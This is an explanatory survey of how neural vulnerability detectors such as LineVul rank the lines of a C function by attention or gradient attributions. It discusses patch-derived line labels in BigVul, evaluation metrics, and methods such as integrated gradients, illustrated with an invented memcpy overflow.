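# Locating vulnerable statements and tokens with function-level detectors: attention, graph attention and gradient attributions

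## From a verdict on a function to a ranking of its lines

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash the program, read its data or take control of it. Programmers look for these flaws with static analysis tools, which compare source code with patterns that security experts wrote by hand, and more recently with neural networks that learn from past vulnerabilities. Most of these networks are function-level detectors, which take the source code of a single function and output a probability that it is vulnerable.

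A function-level detector flags a whole function, whereas a static analyser's warning usually includes a line number. *LineVD* (Hin and Chen, 2022) found that the vulnerable functions in a large C/C++ dataset average 95 lines. The flaw itself is usually small. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) reports that the median security fix in its collection touches two statements, about 7.8% of the function. So even when the verdict is correct, a reviewer may still have to read some ninety lines to find the flaw, and a false alarm means the same amount of reading without finding one. Localisation aims to shorten that reading by ranking or labelling a function's lines according to how likely they are to be vulnerable.

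### One function and its fix

The following C function, invented for illustration, stores a user's name.

```c
1  int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len) {
2      char *dst = u->name;
3      memcpy(dst, src, len);
4      u->name_len = len;
5      return 0;
6  }
```

Line 3 copies `len` bytes from `src` to `dst`, and `dst` points to an array with room for 32 bytes. Nothing compares `len` with 32. If a caller passes 200 bytes, the copy runs 168 bytes past the end of the array and overwrites whatever the program keeps there, which is an out-of-bounds write. The fix inserts two lines between lines 2 and 3:

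```c
+      if (len > sizeof(u->name))
+          return -EINVAL;
```

The patch deletes nothing and modifies nothing, a detail that will matter for the labels.

A neural network cannot work on raw text, so a tokeniser first splits the code into tokens, the units the model takes as input. A token is often a fragment of an identifier. In Hin and Chen's example, `add_one` becomes `add`, `_` and `one`. `name_len` on line 4 would split the same way, and line 3 would begin with something like `mem`, `cpy`, `(`, `dst`. Many detectors build on CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on source code, and accept at most 512 tokens. Because of this limit, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, had to truncate 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in their test set. Lines beyond the cut never reach the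 model, so no method can score them.

A statement is a single instruction of the program. Lines 2 to 5 of `set_name` each hold one statement, though in real C code a statement may span several lines.

Some detectors read a graph of the statements as well as, or instead of, a string of tokens. The usual choice is the program dependence graph (PDG), which Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren introduced for compilers in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*. Its nodes are statements, and its edges are data dependences and control dependences. A data dependence links a statement that sets a value to one that uses it. For example, line 2 sets `dst` and line 3 uses it. A control dependence links a condition to the statements whose execution it decides. The vulnerable version of `set_name` has no condition. After the fix, lines 3, 4 and 5 have a control dependence on the new `if`,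 because they run only when the test is false. The `if` has a data dependence on line 1, where `len` enters the function.

The number 32 is in the definition of `struct user`, which is outside the function, so a function-level detector never receives it. Ouchebara and Dupont count this kind of missing context (a type definition, a macro, a called function) among the frequent reasons why detectors fail.

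### One label per function

To train a detector, researchers collect many functions and label each one vulnerable or not. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) trained LineVul, a detector that ranks lines by a transformer's attention, with the standard cross-entropy loss. For each function, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If `set_name` is labelled "vulnerable", an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The trained model then classifies a function as vulnerable if its output is above 0.5.

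Nothing in that procedure identifies the vulnerable line. The label for `set_name` is the same whether the flaw is on line 3 or line 5, and the model can reduce its training loss by using any property that correlates with the label in the training data. For example, vulnerable functions might be longer, call `memcpy` more often, or come mostly from one project. Properties that correlate with the label but have nothing to do with the flaw are called spurious features.

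An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction. A crude way to compute it for a token is to delete the token and run the detector again. If the detector gives `set_name` a probability of 0.93, and 0.60 without the token `len` on line 3, that token's attribution is 0.33. Published methods instead derive scores from attention weights, gradients or a search for the part of the PDG that is enough to produce the verdict.

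An attribution describes the model. Using it to locate a flaw requires the further assumption that the tokens that contribute most to the verdict are likely to be the vulnerable ones, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn present as their intuition. This assumption can fail even when the verdict is right. Pintore and colleagues show a function that a CodeBERT detector correctly flags, but lines 3 and 5 drive the prediction and the flaw is on line 4.

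### Score, add up, rank

Most locators that work this way follow the same recipe:

1. Score every token of the function, or every node of its graph.
2. Add up the scores of the tokens on each line.
3. Sort the lines by their totals, highest first.

Where the nodes are already statements, the second step has little or nothing to do. For tokens it matters more than it looks. Here is `set_name` with made-up token scores:

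| Line | Tokens | Average token score | Line total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 21 | 0.015 | 0.315 | 1 |
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 8 | 0.015 | 0.120 | 4 |
| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 10 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 2 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 8 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 3 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 3 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 5 |
| 6 `}` | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 6 |

The tokens of the `memcpy` line score twice as high on average as those of the signature, but the signature ranks first because it has so many more tokens that its total is higher. Summing token scores favours long lines. Averaging them would rank the closing brace first, which is worse.

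A locator built this way can be trained without line labels. LineVul, for example, trains only on function labels and derives its ranking from the finished model. Hin and Chen instead train LineVD on a label for each statement, so that it predicts directly which statements are vulnerable. LineVul uses line labels only for evaluation, so an error in them distorts its measured result but doesn't change its ranking. If a locator is trained on line labels that contain a systematic error, the same error appears in the test data, and reproducing it raises the locator's test score.

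### Labels taken from patches

Researchers rarely mark vulnerable lines by hand, because it takes expert time, and instead infer them from fixes. They follow links from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, to the commit (recorded code change) that fixed each one. They label the old version of each function the commit changed as vulnerable, and the lines the commit deleted or modified as the vulnerable lines.

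For `set_name` this gives nothing. The patch only adds code, so the old version has no deleted line and its label is empty.

Fixes that only insert code are common. Ouchebara and Dupont found that 5,194 of the 15,932 vulnerable C/C++ functions in their dataset VulSpot (32.6%) received such a fix. For 4,248 of these functions, comparing the old and new lines marks no line. For the other 946 it marks the wrong ones, such as a harmless line that the patch re-indented when it wrapped it in a new `if`. The share of insert-only fixes is 29.3% among out-of-bounds writes like the one in `set_name` and 42.3% among memory leaks. In *VERCATION* (2024), a study of how to identify the software versions that a vulnerability affects, 21 of 74 security patches only insert code.

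In *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021) used the PDG to handle added code. Their system, IVDetect, explains a graph-based detector by picking out a subgraph, and they count the explanation as correct if it contains any statement with a data or control dependence on an added statement. Hin and Chen turned this into a labelling rule that marks as vulnerable the deleted lines and every line that depends on an added line.

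Applied to `set_name`, the rule now marks too many lines instead of none. Lines 3, 4 and 5 all depend on the new check, so even `return 0;` counts as vulnerable. The rule may mark more lines still, because the direction of the dependence is not settled. In Hin and Chen's worked example, a timer function from the Linux kernel, they mark lines that the added line depends on: two that set variables it uses, and the condition it sits under. If the rule covers both directions, it also marks line 1, which makes four lines out of six.

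In VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont use a narrower rule that ties each group of inserted statements to the one existing statement it protects. For a new length check, that statement is the copy that uses the length, so the rule labels only line 3 of `set_name`. It finds a location for 99.3% of the functions with empty labels, but the locations are not equally good. The link is based on a specific pattern, such as a check and the use it guards, for 54.5% of the functions, and only on a shared identifier for 27.7%. The manual audit of the rules is still to come.

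Patches that do delete lines cause a different problem, because developers rarely commit a security fix alone. *ActiveClean* (2023) gives an example of a commit that changes 12 lines, only one of which fixes the bug, a division by zero. The rest is refactoring, and a rule that labels every deleted line as vulnerable would also label the lines deleted in the refactoring.

### BigVul

Most published localisation results use the BigVul dataset. To build it, Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, crawled the CVE records from 2002 to 2019 and traced them to fixing commits in 348 open-source projects, including Chrome, Linux and Android. This gave 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types. The original release has about 265,000 functions, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn used a version with 188,636, which Pintore and colleagues took over from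 them. In that version, 10,900 functions (about 5.7%) are vulnerable, and 44,603 of the roughly five million lines (0.88%) are labelled vulnerable. The median vulnerable function has 7% of its lines labelled, and the middle half of the vulnerable functions have between 2.5% and 20%.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn chose BigVul partly because, in 2022, they knew of no other vulnerability dataset with line labels. But its function labels are poor. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, read 70 functions labelled vulnerable and judged 54.3% of the labels correct. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite an earlier audit that put the figure at 25%. The figures probably differ partly because the two audits defined a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues checked whether the changed lines were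 related to the reported vulnerability and counted ambiguous cases as correct. In the stricter audit, the function itself had to be vulnerable, and cases where the flaw was spread over several functions were rejected.

By either estimate, a large share of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul are not vulnerable, so their line labels are wrong too. Of the errors that Croft and colleagues found, 46.9% come from fixes traced to the wrong commit, mostly in Chromium, which supplies 36% of the vulnerable entries. Another 28.1% are clean-up changes that accompany a real fix, and 25% are changes unrelated to the fix. When they tested a LineVul model against corrected labels, its precision fell by 50%.

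BigVul also contains copies. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set appear word for word in the training set. It is unclear how much this inflates results. When Croft and colleagues removed duplicates between the two sets, LineVul's score on a standard correlation measure fell only from 0.830 to 0.829. Something in the dataset does inflate detection scores, however. Ding and colleagues report that the same type of model, StarCoder2, reached an F1 score (explained below) of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul, their own dataset with stricter labels, no copies and a split by date. High detection scores on BigVul are therefore weak evidence that a model bases its verdicts on the flaws, and an attribution can only point to what the model actually uses.

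### How to measure a ranking

*Top-k accuracy* is the share of vulnerable functions with at least one labelled vulnerable line among the k highest-ranked lines. If 65 of 100 functions have one among their ten highest-ranked lines, Top-10 accuracy is 65%. BigVul has about four labelled lines per vulnerable function. As a baseline, randomly ranking the lines of a 95-line function with four labelled lines puts at least one of them in the top ten 36% of the time. Vulnerable functions shorter than ten lines, such as `set_name`, always count as successes for Top-10 accuracy. Fu and Tantithamthavorn count 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions as that short.

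*Initial false alarms* (IFA) is the number of harmless lines a reviewer reads before reaching the first labelled one. In the ranking of `set_name` above, the signature comes before the `memcpy` line, so the IFA is 1 when line 3 is the label.

*First rank* is the position of the first labelled line, here 2, and *mean first rank* is its average over functions. A few bad cases can raise the average sharply. For example, first ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 36 average 10, although three of the four are 1 or 2. Li and colleagues also leave out every statement that their explanation did not select, so a method that selects very little can still get a good mean.

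*Line F1* needs a yes or no for each line instead of a ranking. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged lines that are labelled vulnerable) and recall (the share of lines labelled vulnerable that the method flags). If line 3 is the only line labelled vulnerable, flagging the top two lines of `set_name` gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

All of these numbers depend on the labelling rule. The ranking of `set_name` stays the same in each row of this table:

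| Rule for the vulnerable lines | Labelled lines | First rank | IFA | F1 of the top two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or modified lines | none | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Lines that depend on the new check | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus lines that the check depends on | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The statement that the check protects | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the third rule, the function signature counts as a perfect hit, even though it ranks first in the toy scores only because of its length.

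*Effort at 20% recall* is the fraction of a test set's lines that a reviewer must read to find 20% of all labelled lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn sort the functions by predicted probability and the lines inside each flagged function by line score, and the reviewer reads in that order. In a set of 10,000 lines with 50 labelled ones, if the reviewer reaches the tenth labelled line after 120 lines, the effort is 1.2%, whereas reading in random order would take about 20%. On Fu and Tantithamthavorn's BigVul test set of 504,886 lines, an effort of 0.75% is 3,786 lines. A companion measure, recall at 1% of lines, is the share of labelled lines found in the first 1% of lines read.

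The effort figure also counts the detector's misses, because a labelled line in a function that the detector passed as safe does not appear on the reviewer's list. Fu and Tantithamthavorn compute top-k accuracy only on the vulnerable functions that the detector classified correctly, so their figure excludes the misses. Li and colleagues restrict their evaluation in the same way. If a detector finds 50 of 100 vulnerable functions and ranks a labelled line in the top ten for 40 of those, its Top-10 accuracy is 80%, but a reviewer gets a useful pointer for only 40 of the 100 functions. Fidelity measures track how much the prediction changes when the parts that an attribution marks as important are removed. They need no line labels, but they test whether the attribution reflects the model's behaviour, not whether it locates the flaw.

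## LineVul: ranking lines by a transformer's attention

Fu and Tantithamthavorn's LineVul ranks lines without extra training, because it uses the attention weights it already computes when classifying a function. Several later studies adopted the method or used it as a baseline.

### The detector

LineVul starts from CodeBERT, which Feng and colleagues pre-trained on 20 GB of source code in six languages, none of them C or C++. CodeBERT is a transformer, a neural network that represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors in every layer. It has 12 layers, and each vector holds 768 numbers. At the start, a vector encodes only which token it stands for and the token's position in the function. In each layer, 12 attention heads add information from the other tokens to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

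Fu and Tantithamthavorn put one linear layer on top, which uses the last layer's output to predict whether the function is vulnerable. They then fine-tuned the whole network, continuing its training on the function labels in 80% of BigVul. They used another 10% to choose the best version of the model and the last 10% to test it. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

On the test functions, the detector reached a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.91. The best earlier system, IVDetect, had an F1 of 0.35, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn copied from its developers because they could not get the published scripts to run. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski retrained LineVul in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) and got an F1 of 0.92, so the score is reproducible on BigVul. But when Pintore and colleagues trained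 the same architecture on Devign, another collection of C functions, its F1 on BigVul was only 0.11.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn also tested the system with parts removed or replaced. F1 fell to 0.80 without pre-training, and to 0.42 with a tokeniser that keeps whole words instead of splitting them into fragments. They suspect that a whole-word model cannot represent the many rare identifiers in source code. A less welcome explanation, which their experiment cannot rule out, is that fragments of identifiers may help the model to recognise a project by its naming habits.

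### Self-attention

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in CodeBERT (768 divided by 12 heads). The attention weight of token i on token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

```
A[i,j] = exp(q_i · k_j / √64) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √64)
```

The denominator sums over all tokens m, so the weights for each token i add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted in these proportions. A[i,j] is therefore the weight of token j's value vector in the output for token i.

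Take four tokens from the `memcpy` line of `set_name` and pretend that they are the whole input. Suppose that the query of `len` has dot products of 12.8, 5.6, 0 and 5.6 with the keys of `memcpy`, `dst`, `src` and `len`. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 1.6, 0.7, 0 and 0.7. The exponentials are 4.95, 2.01, 1 and 2.01, which add up to about 10, so the weights are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. These form the last row of weights in this table, and the other rows are invented in the same spirit:

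| Token i | from `memcpy` | from `dst` | from `src` | from `len` | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| `dst` | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| `src` | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| `len` | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **Column total** | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 4.00 |

### From weights to line scores

LineVul scores a token by the attention it receives, which is its column total, added up over all heads h. A line's score is the sum over its tokens:

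```
score(j)    = Σ_h Σ_i A_h[i,j]
score(line) = Σ score(j) over the tokens j on that line
```

In the table, `len` has the highest score, 1.60, because the other three tokens take a large part of their input from it. If a second head had column totals of 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, the scores would become 2.3, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.2, and `memcpy` would move ahead of `len`. LineVul weights every head equally, whether or not its output affects the verdict.

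The sum must run down each column, not along each row. A row sum gives a token's outgoing attention, which is 1 for every token in every head. With 12 heads, every token would score exactly 12, and the ranking would depend only on how many tokens a line has. Pintore and colleagues define the weights as above, but their printed formula for LineVul's score sums along the row. This is probably a slip in the notation, because they report different results for the first and last layers, which the printed formula could not produce.

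Accounts of LineVul also differ on which layers it uses. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they sum the attention scores from each of the 12 encoder layers, while Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses only the first. LineVul's released code uses only the first layer. It gets the model's attention weights, takes element 0 of the result, and then takes element 0 of that. The library documentation quoted in the forum thread *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?* describes the result as a tuple with one entry per layer, each with the dimensions batch, heads, tokens and tokens. The first 0 therefore selects the first layer, and the second selects the first function in the batch. A loop then runs over the 12 heads, although a comment in the code describes this as going "into the layer". The mix-up is easy to miss because CodeBERT also has 12 layers, so the loop would run 12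 times either way.

Inside the loop, the code sums each column of each head's attention matrix. It sets the scores of the start and end tokens to zero and splits the token list into lines at each newline character.

LineVul reads attention only from the first layer, so the 11 later layers and the final classifier have no influence on the line ranking. The paper's description does not make this clear. If someone replaced the classifier with one that gave the opposite verdict on every function, the ranking would stay the same. The first layer computes its queries and keys from the starting vectors, which encode only each token's identity and position. The attention weight of `len` on `memcpy` therefore depends on which tokens the function contains and where they are, and the model has not yet combined `dst` with the line that defines it. Fine-tuning also adjusts the first layer, so the function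 labels can affect its parameters, but the effect could be small because the later layers mostly determine the verdict.

### Why long lines score high

Each token distributes a total attention of 1 in each head, so the attention received by all tokens together equals the number of heads times the number of tokens, an average of 12 per token. A line's score is its number of tokens times the average attention those tokens receive.

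`set_name` has 51 tokens by the count used earlier, or 53 with the two markers. The next table leaves out the padding that fills short inputs up to 512 positions. It shows each line's score first with every token's attention spread evenly over the input, and then with invented uneven weights.

| Line | Tokens | Score with even attention | Invented average per token | Score | Rank by sum | Rank by average |
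|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 21 | 252 | 10 | 210 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 8 | 96 | 9 | 72 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 10 | 120 | 18 | 180 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 8 | 96 | 11 | 88 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 3 | 36 | 8 | 24 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 `}` | 1 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 1 |

The signature again ranks above the vulnerable line. Line 3's average attention is 1.8 times the signature's, but it would need to be 2.1 times, the ratio of the two lengths, to tie. The column for even attention is more worrying, because weights that carry no information still put line 3 second, with one false alarm before it, simply because it is the second-longest line. On this function, the evaluation therefore gives the same result for an informative head and a useless one.

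Averaging puts the closing brace first, as it did with the earlier scores. Subtracting 12 per token from each line's sum, which LineVul does not do, would put line 3 first, at +60, and the signature last, at −42.

Length here is the number of tokens, which depends on the tokeniser. In Fu and Tantithamthavorn's example, the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` splits into eight tokens, so each mention adds eight scores to the line's total, while `len` adds one. Attention weights are never negative, so each further token can only raise a line's score. Integrated gradients can assign negative scores, which cancel positive ones on the same line.

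Favouring long lines may even help on BigVul. A call with several arguments has more places for a mistake than `return 0;`, and a line that a patch rewrites may well be longer than average. Comparing LineVul with a ranking by token count alone would show how much of its result comes from length, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn do not include that baseline.

### Results on BigVul

LineVul ranks a labelled line among the top ten in 65% of the vulnerable test functions that it correctly flags. Five gradient-based explanation methods applied to the same detector do so in 52% to 58% of cases, and the static analyser CppCheck does so in 15%. The median number of initial false alarms is 1 for LineVul and 3 to 4 for the gradient methods.

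The detector flags 86% of vulnerable functions, and the top-ten hit rate on those is 65%, so the ranking succeeds for about 56% of all vulnerable functions. Recall is lower for some types of flaw. The detector flags 18 of the 24 functions with an out-of-bounds write, the flaw in `set_name`, so a quarter of them get no ranking.

A reviewer who reads lines in LineVul's order finds 20% of all lines labelled vulnerable after reading 0.75% of the test set, compared with 1.06% for the best gradient method and 13% for CppCheck. If the test set has the same share of labelled lines as BigVul as a whole (0.88%), that 20% is about 890 lines, so roughly one in four of the 3,786 lines read is labelled. The share would be one in 114 across the test set and is one in 14 in the median vulnerable function. Much of the saving therefore comes from the detector's choice of functions, which does not depend on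 the attention scores, and ranking the lines improves the share by a further factor of about three.

LineVul cannot find vulnerable lines beyond its 512-token limit, and Al Debeyan and colleagues found that 69% of the vulnerable lines in BigVul lie there. If the test set is similar, LineVul could find at most 31% of the labelled lines, however well it ranked them, and its 24% recall after 1% of the lines would be most of what is attainable. When Al Debeyan and colleagues replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model for longer inputs, and let it read 1,024 tokens, recall on functions rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The longer input brought no gain on a version of BigVul from which they had removed comments and some faulty entries.

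### Ten lines drawn at random

Whether 65% is a good result depends on what luck would achieve. Suppose a function has 40 lines, 3 of them labelled, and a reviewer draws ten lines at random. The draw fails only if all three labelled lines are among the 30 that the reviewer leaves out, and the probability of that is

```
30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 = 0.41
```

so the draw succeeds 59% of the time. For a function of 95 lines with 7 labelled, the same calculation gives 55%. In both cases about 7% of the lines carry a label, as in BigVul's median vulnerable function.

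The README file of the *LineVul Replication Package* also lists accuracies for shorter lists, which allow a fuller comparison:

| | LineVul | CppCheck | Random, 3 of 40 lines | Random, 7 of 95 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Top-3 | 31% | 9% | 21% | 21% |
| Top-5 | 46% | 12% | 34% | 32% |
| Top-10 | 65% | 15% | 59% | 55% |

The random columns are illustrations, not baselines for the dataset. A proper baseline would average the chance of a hit over every test function, and functions differ widely. About 17% of BigVul's vulnerable functions are too short to fail the Top-10 test. If such functions are equally common among those behind the 65%, and all have labelled lines, LineVul's accuracy on the remaining functions is about 58%. The illustrations also ignore functions that lower LineVul's score because it has no chance of a hit, either because the patch only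 inserted code or because the labelled lines lie beyond the token limit.

CppCheck scores far below random selection. It reports only lines that match one of its patterns, so it presumably gives no warning for most of these functions. Its 15% reflects how rarely it reports the labelled line, and is a poor baseline for a method that always returns ten lines.

Initial false alarms distinguish LineVul from a random order much more clearly than Top-10 accuracy does. In both illustrations, the median number of harmless lines before the first labelled one is 8 for a random order and 1 for LineVul. But LineVul's median is inconsistent with the accuracies in the README. A median of 1 means that at least half of the functions have a labelled line in the first two places, while according to the README only 31% have one in the first three. The two figures would disagree even if the median covered only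 functions with a labelled line in the top ten.

A later replication supports the more favourable figure. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the attention ranking on BigVul and averaged over ten random seeds. It reports a median of 2 false alarms and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.436. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first labelled line in each function, counted as 0 if no labelled line is in the top ten. The README's accuracies would give only 0.27 even if every labelled line had the best rank its group permits, so its values for short lists are probably too low. Attention does seem to rank some labelled lines near the top.

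Their Top-10 accuracy, 71.4%, is also higher than the original 65%. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to having dropped functions that are labelled vulnerable but have no usable line labels. This would explain the whole gap if about one in eleven flagged functions had no usable line labels. On average, 19% of the ten highest-ranked lines are labelled, compared with about 7% of randomly chosen lines in the illustrations.

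### Attention as an explanation

A ranking can find labelled lines without showing what the model based its prediction on. Researchers were already debating whether attention weights explain predictions before LineVul. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that classify text and answer questions. They found that attention weights often correlate weakly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights for a given input with very different ones and barely change the prediction, which suggested that the original weights were not the reason for it.

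In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the replacement weights separately for each input, whereas a trained model must produce its weights for all inputs from the same parameters. Finding other weights that work for one sentence does not show that a model could have learned them. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the meaning of "explanation". Weights may offer one reasonable account of a prediction without being the only possible one.

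Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite both papers and side with Wiegreffe and Pinter, arguing from their result that attention locates labelled lines better than the gradient methods do. This result is good evidence that the ranking is useful, at least compared with those methods. It is weak evidence about the dispute, because a ranking can agree with the line labels without reflecting what influenced the verdict. For example, it could match the labels because vulnerable lines tend to be long. Fu and Tantithamthavorn do not measure fidelity, which would test the influence directly.

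Attention is also harder to defend as an explanation in LineVul than in the networks in the original dispute. Those networks had a single attention layer close to the output, so its weights affected the prediction fairly directly. LineVul uses attention from the first layer, the furthest from the output. Comparing its line ranking with one from CodeBERT's first layer before fine-tuning would show whether the ranking's accuracy depends on what the detector learned about vulnerabilities. Fu and Tantithamthavorn report no such comparison. Pintore and colleagues compared LineVul's line scores with BigVul's labels and found little overlap, whether they used the first layer or the last.

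### Attention from other detectors

A detector trained on a different task should distribute its attention differently. *MultiVD* (Curto, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) gives CodeBERT two classifiers instead of one. The first predicts whether a function is vulnerable, and the second assigns it one of the 15 most frequent vulnerability types in BigVul. Training minimises the average of the two losses. Removing entries with unusable type labels or rarer types left 126,313 functions, 7,089 of them vulnerable.

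The additional task improved detection. F1 for classifying functions as vulnerable or not was 95.5%, compared with 91.8% for a LineVul model they retrained on the same data, and recall rose from 87.2% to 93.9%. When they applied LineVul's attention scoring to the new model, localisation got slightly worse. Top-10 accuracy was 63%, and the number of initial false alarms averaged 5.22, with a median of 2. For LineVul, the replication package's README lists 65% and an average of 4.56, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn report a median of 1.

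Curto and colleagues offer two reasons. First, a model that also has to name the type of flaw may attend to tokens that reveal the type, and these need not be on the vulnerable line. Second, the test counts only correctly flagged functions, and the new model flags more of them, so its average includes functions that LineVul missed, in which the vulnerable lines may be harder to locate. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, and a gap of two points may not need either of them.

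LineVul's hit rate is 65% on 87.2% of the vulnerable functions, and MultiVD's is 63% on 93.9% of them. Over all vulnerable functions, the rates are 57% for LineVul and 59% for MultiVD. The test sets differ, so the order could easily reverse on common data, but a reviewer who starts from unlabelled code has no reason to prefer LineVul based on these numbers.

In both cases the attention comes from a model fine-tuned on vulnerability labels. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) uses attention from a general language model and keeps the weights from every layer, whereas LineVul keeps the weights from one.

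Kalouptsoglou and colleagues also object to attention rankings on more practical grounds. A ranking contains every line of the function, so it doesn't show the reviewer how many lines are vulnerable or when to stop reading. It also reflects any spurious features the detector has learned. In *LocVul* they train a separate model, CodeT5, to write out the vulnerable lines of a flagged function. On the same data, its Top-10 accuracy is 82.8%, compared with 71.4% for the attention ranking, and its median number of initial false alarms is 0. Its output matches the labelled lines exactly for about 60% of the functions. Unlike LineVul, this model needs line labels for training.

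## Integrated gradients and related methods applied to LineVul

LineVul ranks lines by attention from its first layer, so the later layers and the classifier have no effect on the ranking. Gradient-based attributions instead measure how the detector's output responds to changes in the input, which involves every layer. Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested five of these methods as alternatives to attention for ranking lines. Al Debeyan and colleagues used one of the five to check whether LineVul's correct predictions depend on the vulnerable lines.

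### Saliency and gradient times input

F(x) is the probability that the detector gives to "vulnerable", and x_i is one of the numbers in its input. The gradient ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which F changes with x_i. If it is 0.3, raising x_i by 0.01 raises F by about 0.003. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all inputs, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each token.

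Saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, uses the size of the gradient as the score:

```
saliency_i = |∂F/∂x_i|
```

The absolute value removes the sign, so an input that pushes the output towards "safe" can score as high as one that pushes it towards "vulnerable". Gradient times input keeps the sign:

```
(gradient × input)_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i
```

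In a linear model, the product of an input and its gradient is exactly what that input adds to the output. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, the products are 6 and −4, and the output is their sum, 2. A neural network is not linear, and its gradient describes its behaviour only very close to the input x.

Saliency and gradient times input can miss an input's effect where the output has stopped responding to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x an attribution of 0, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

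Deleting tokens can fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. The same would happen if either `memcpy` or `len` were enough for a detector to flag `set_name`.

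The output also flattens when the classifier is very confident. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score from which the classifier computes it, and that factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Because it shrinks every token's gradient equally, the ranking of the lines stays the same. Flat regions inside the network are more serious because they can affect only some tokens.

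### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat regions by adding up gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input chosen to carry no information, and ends at the real input x:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα
```

In the example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so its average along the path is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

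The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If a detector outputs 0.93 for `set_name` and 0.04 for the baseline, the scores add up to 0.89.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value, and they advise checking the total against F(x) − F(x′). In the example, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.993 with 300. Each point needs its own backward pass, so the method takes up to a few hundred times as much computation as saliency.

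Completeness fixes the total but does little to constrain how the method divides it among the tokens. An attribution that gave all 0.89 to the closing brace would also satisfy completeness.

### DeepLift and the SHAP variants

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLift also compares the input with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both inputs, records how much each unit's activation differs, and passes those differences back layer by layer. For a non-linear unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the output rises by 1 while x rises by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and x gets a score of 1. The scores again add up to the total change. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLift can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

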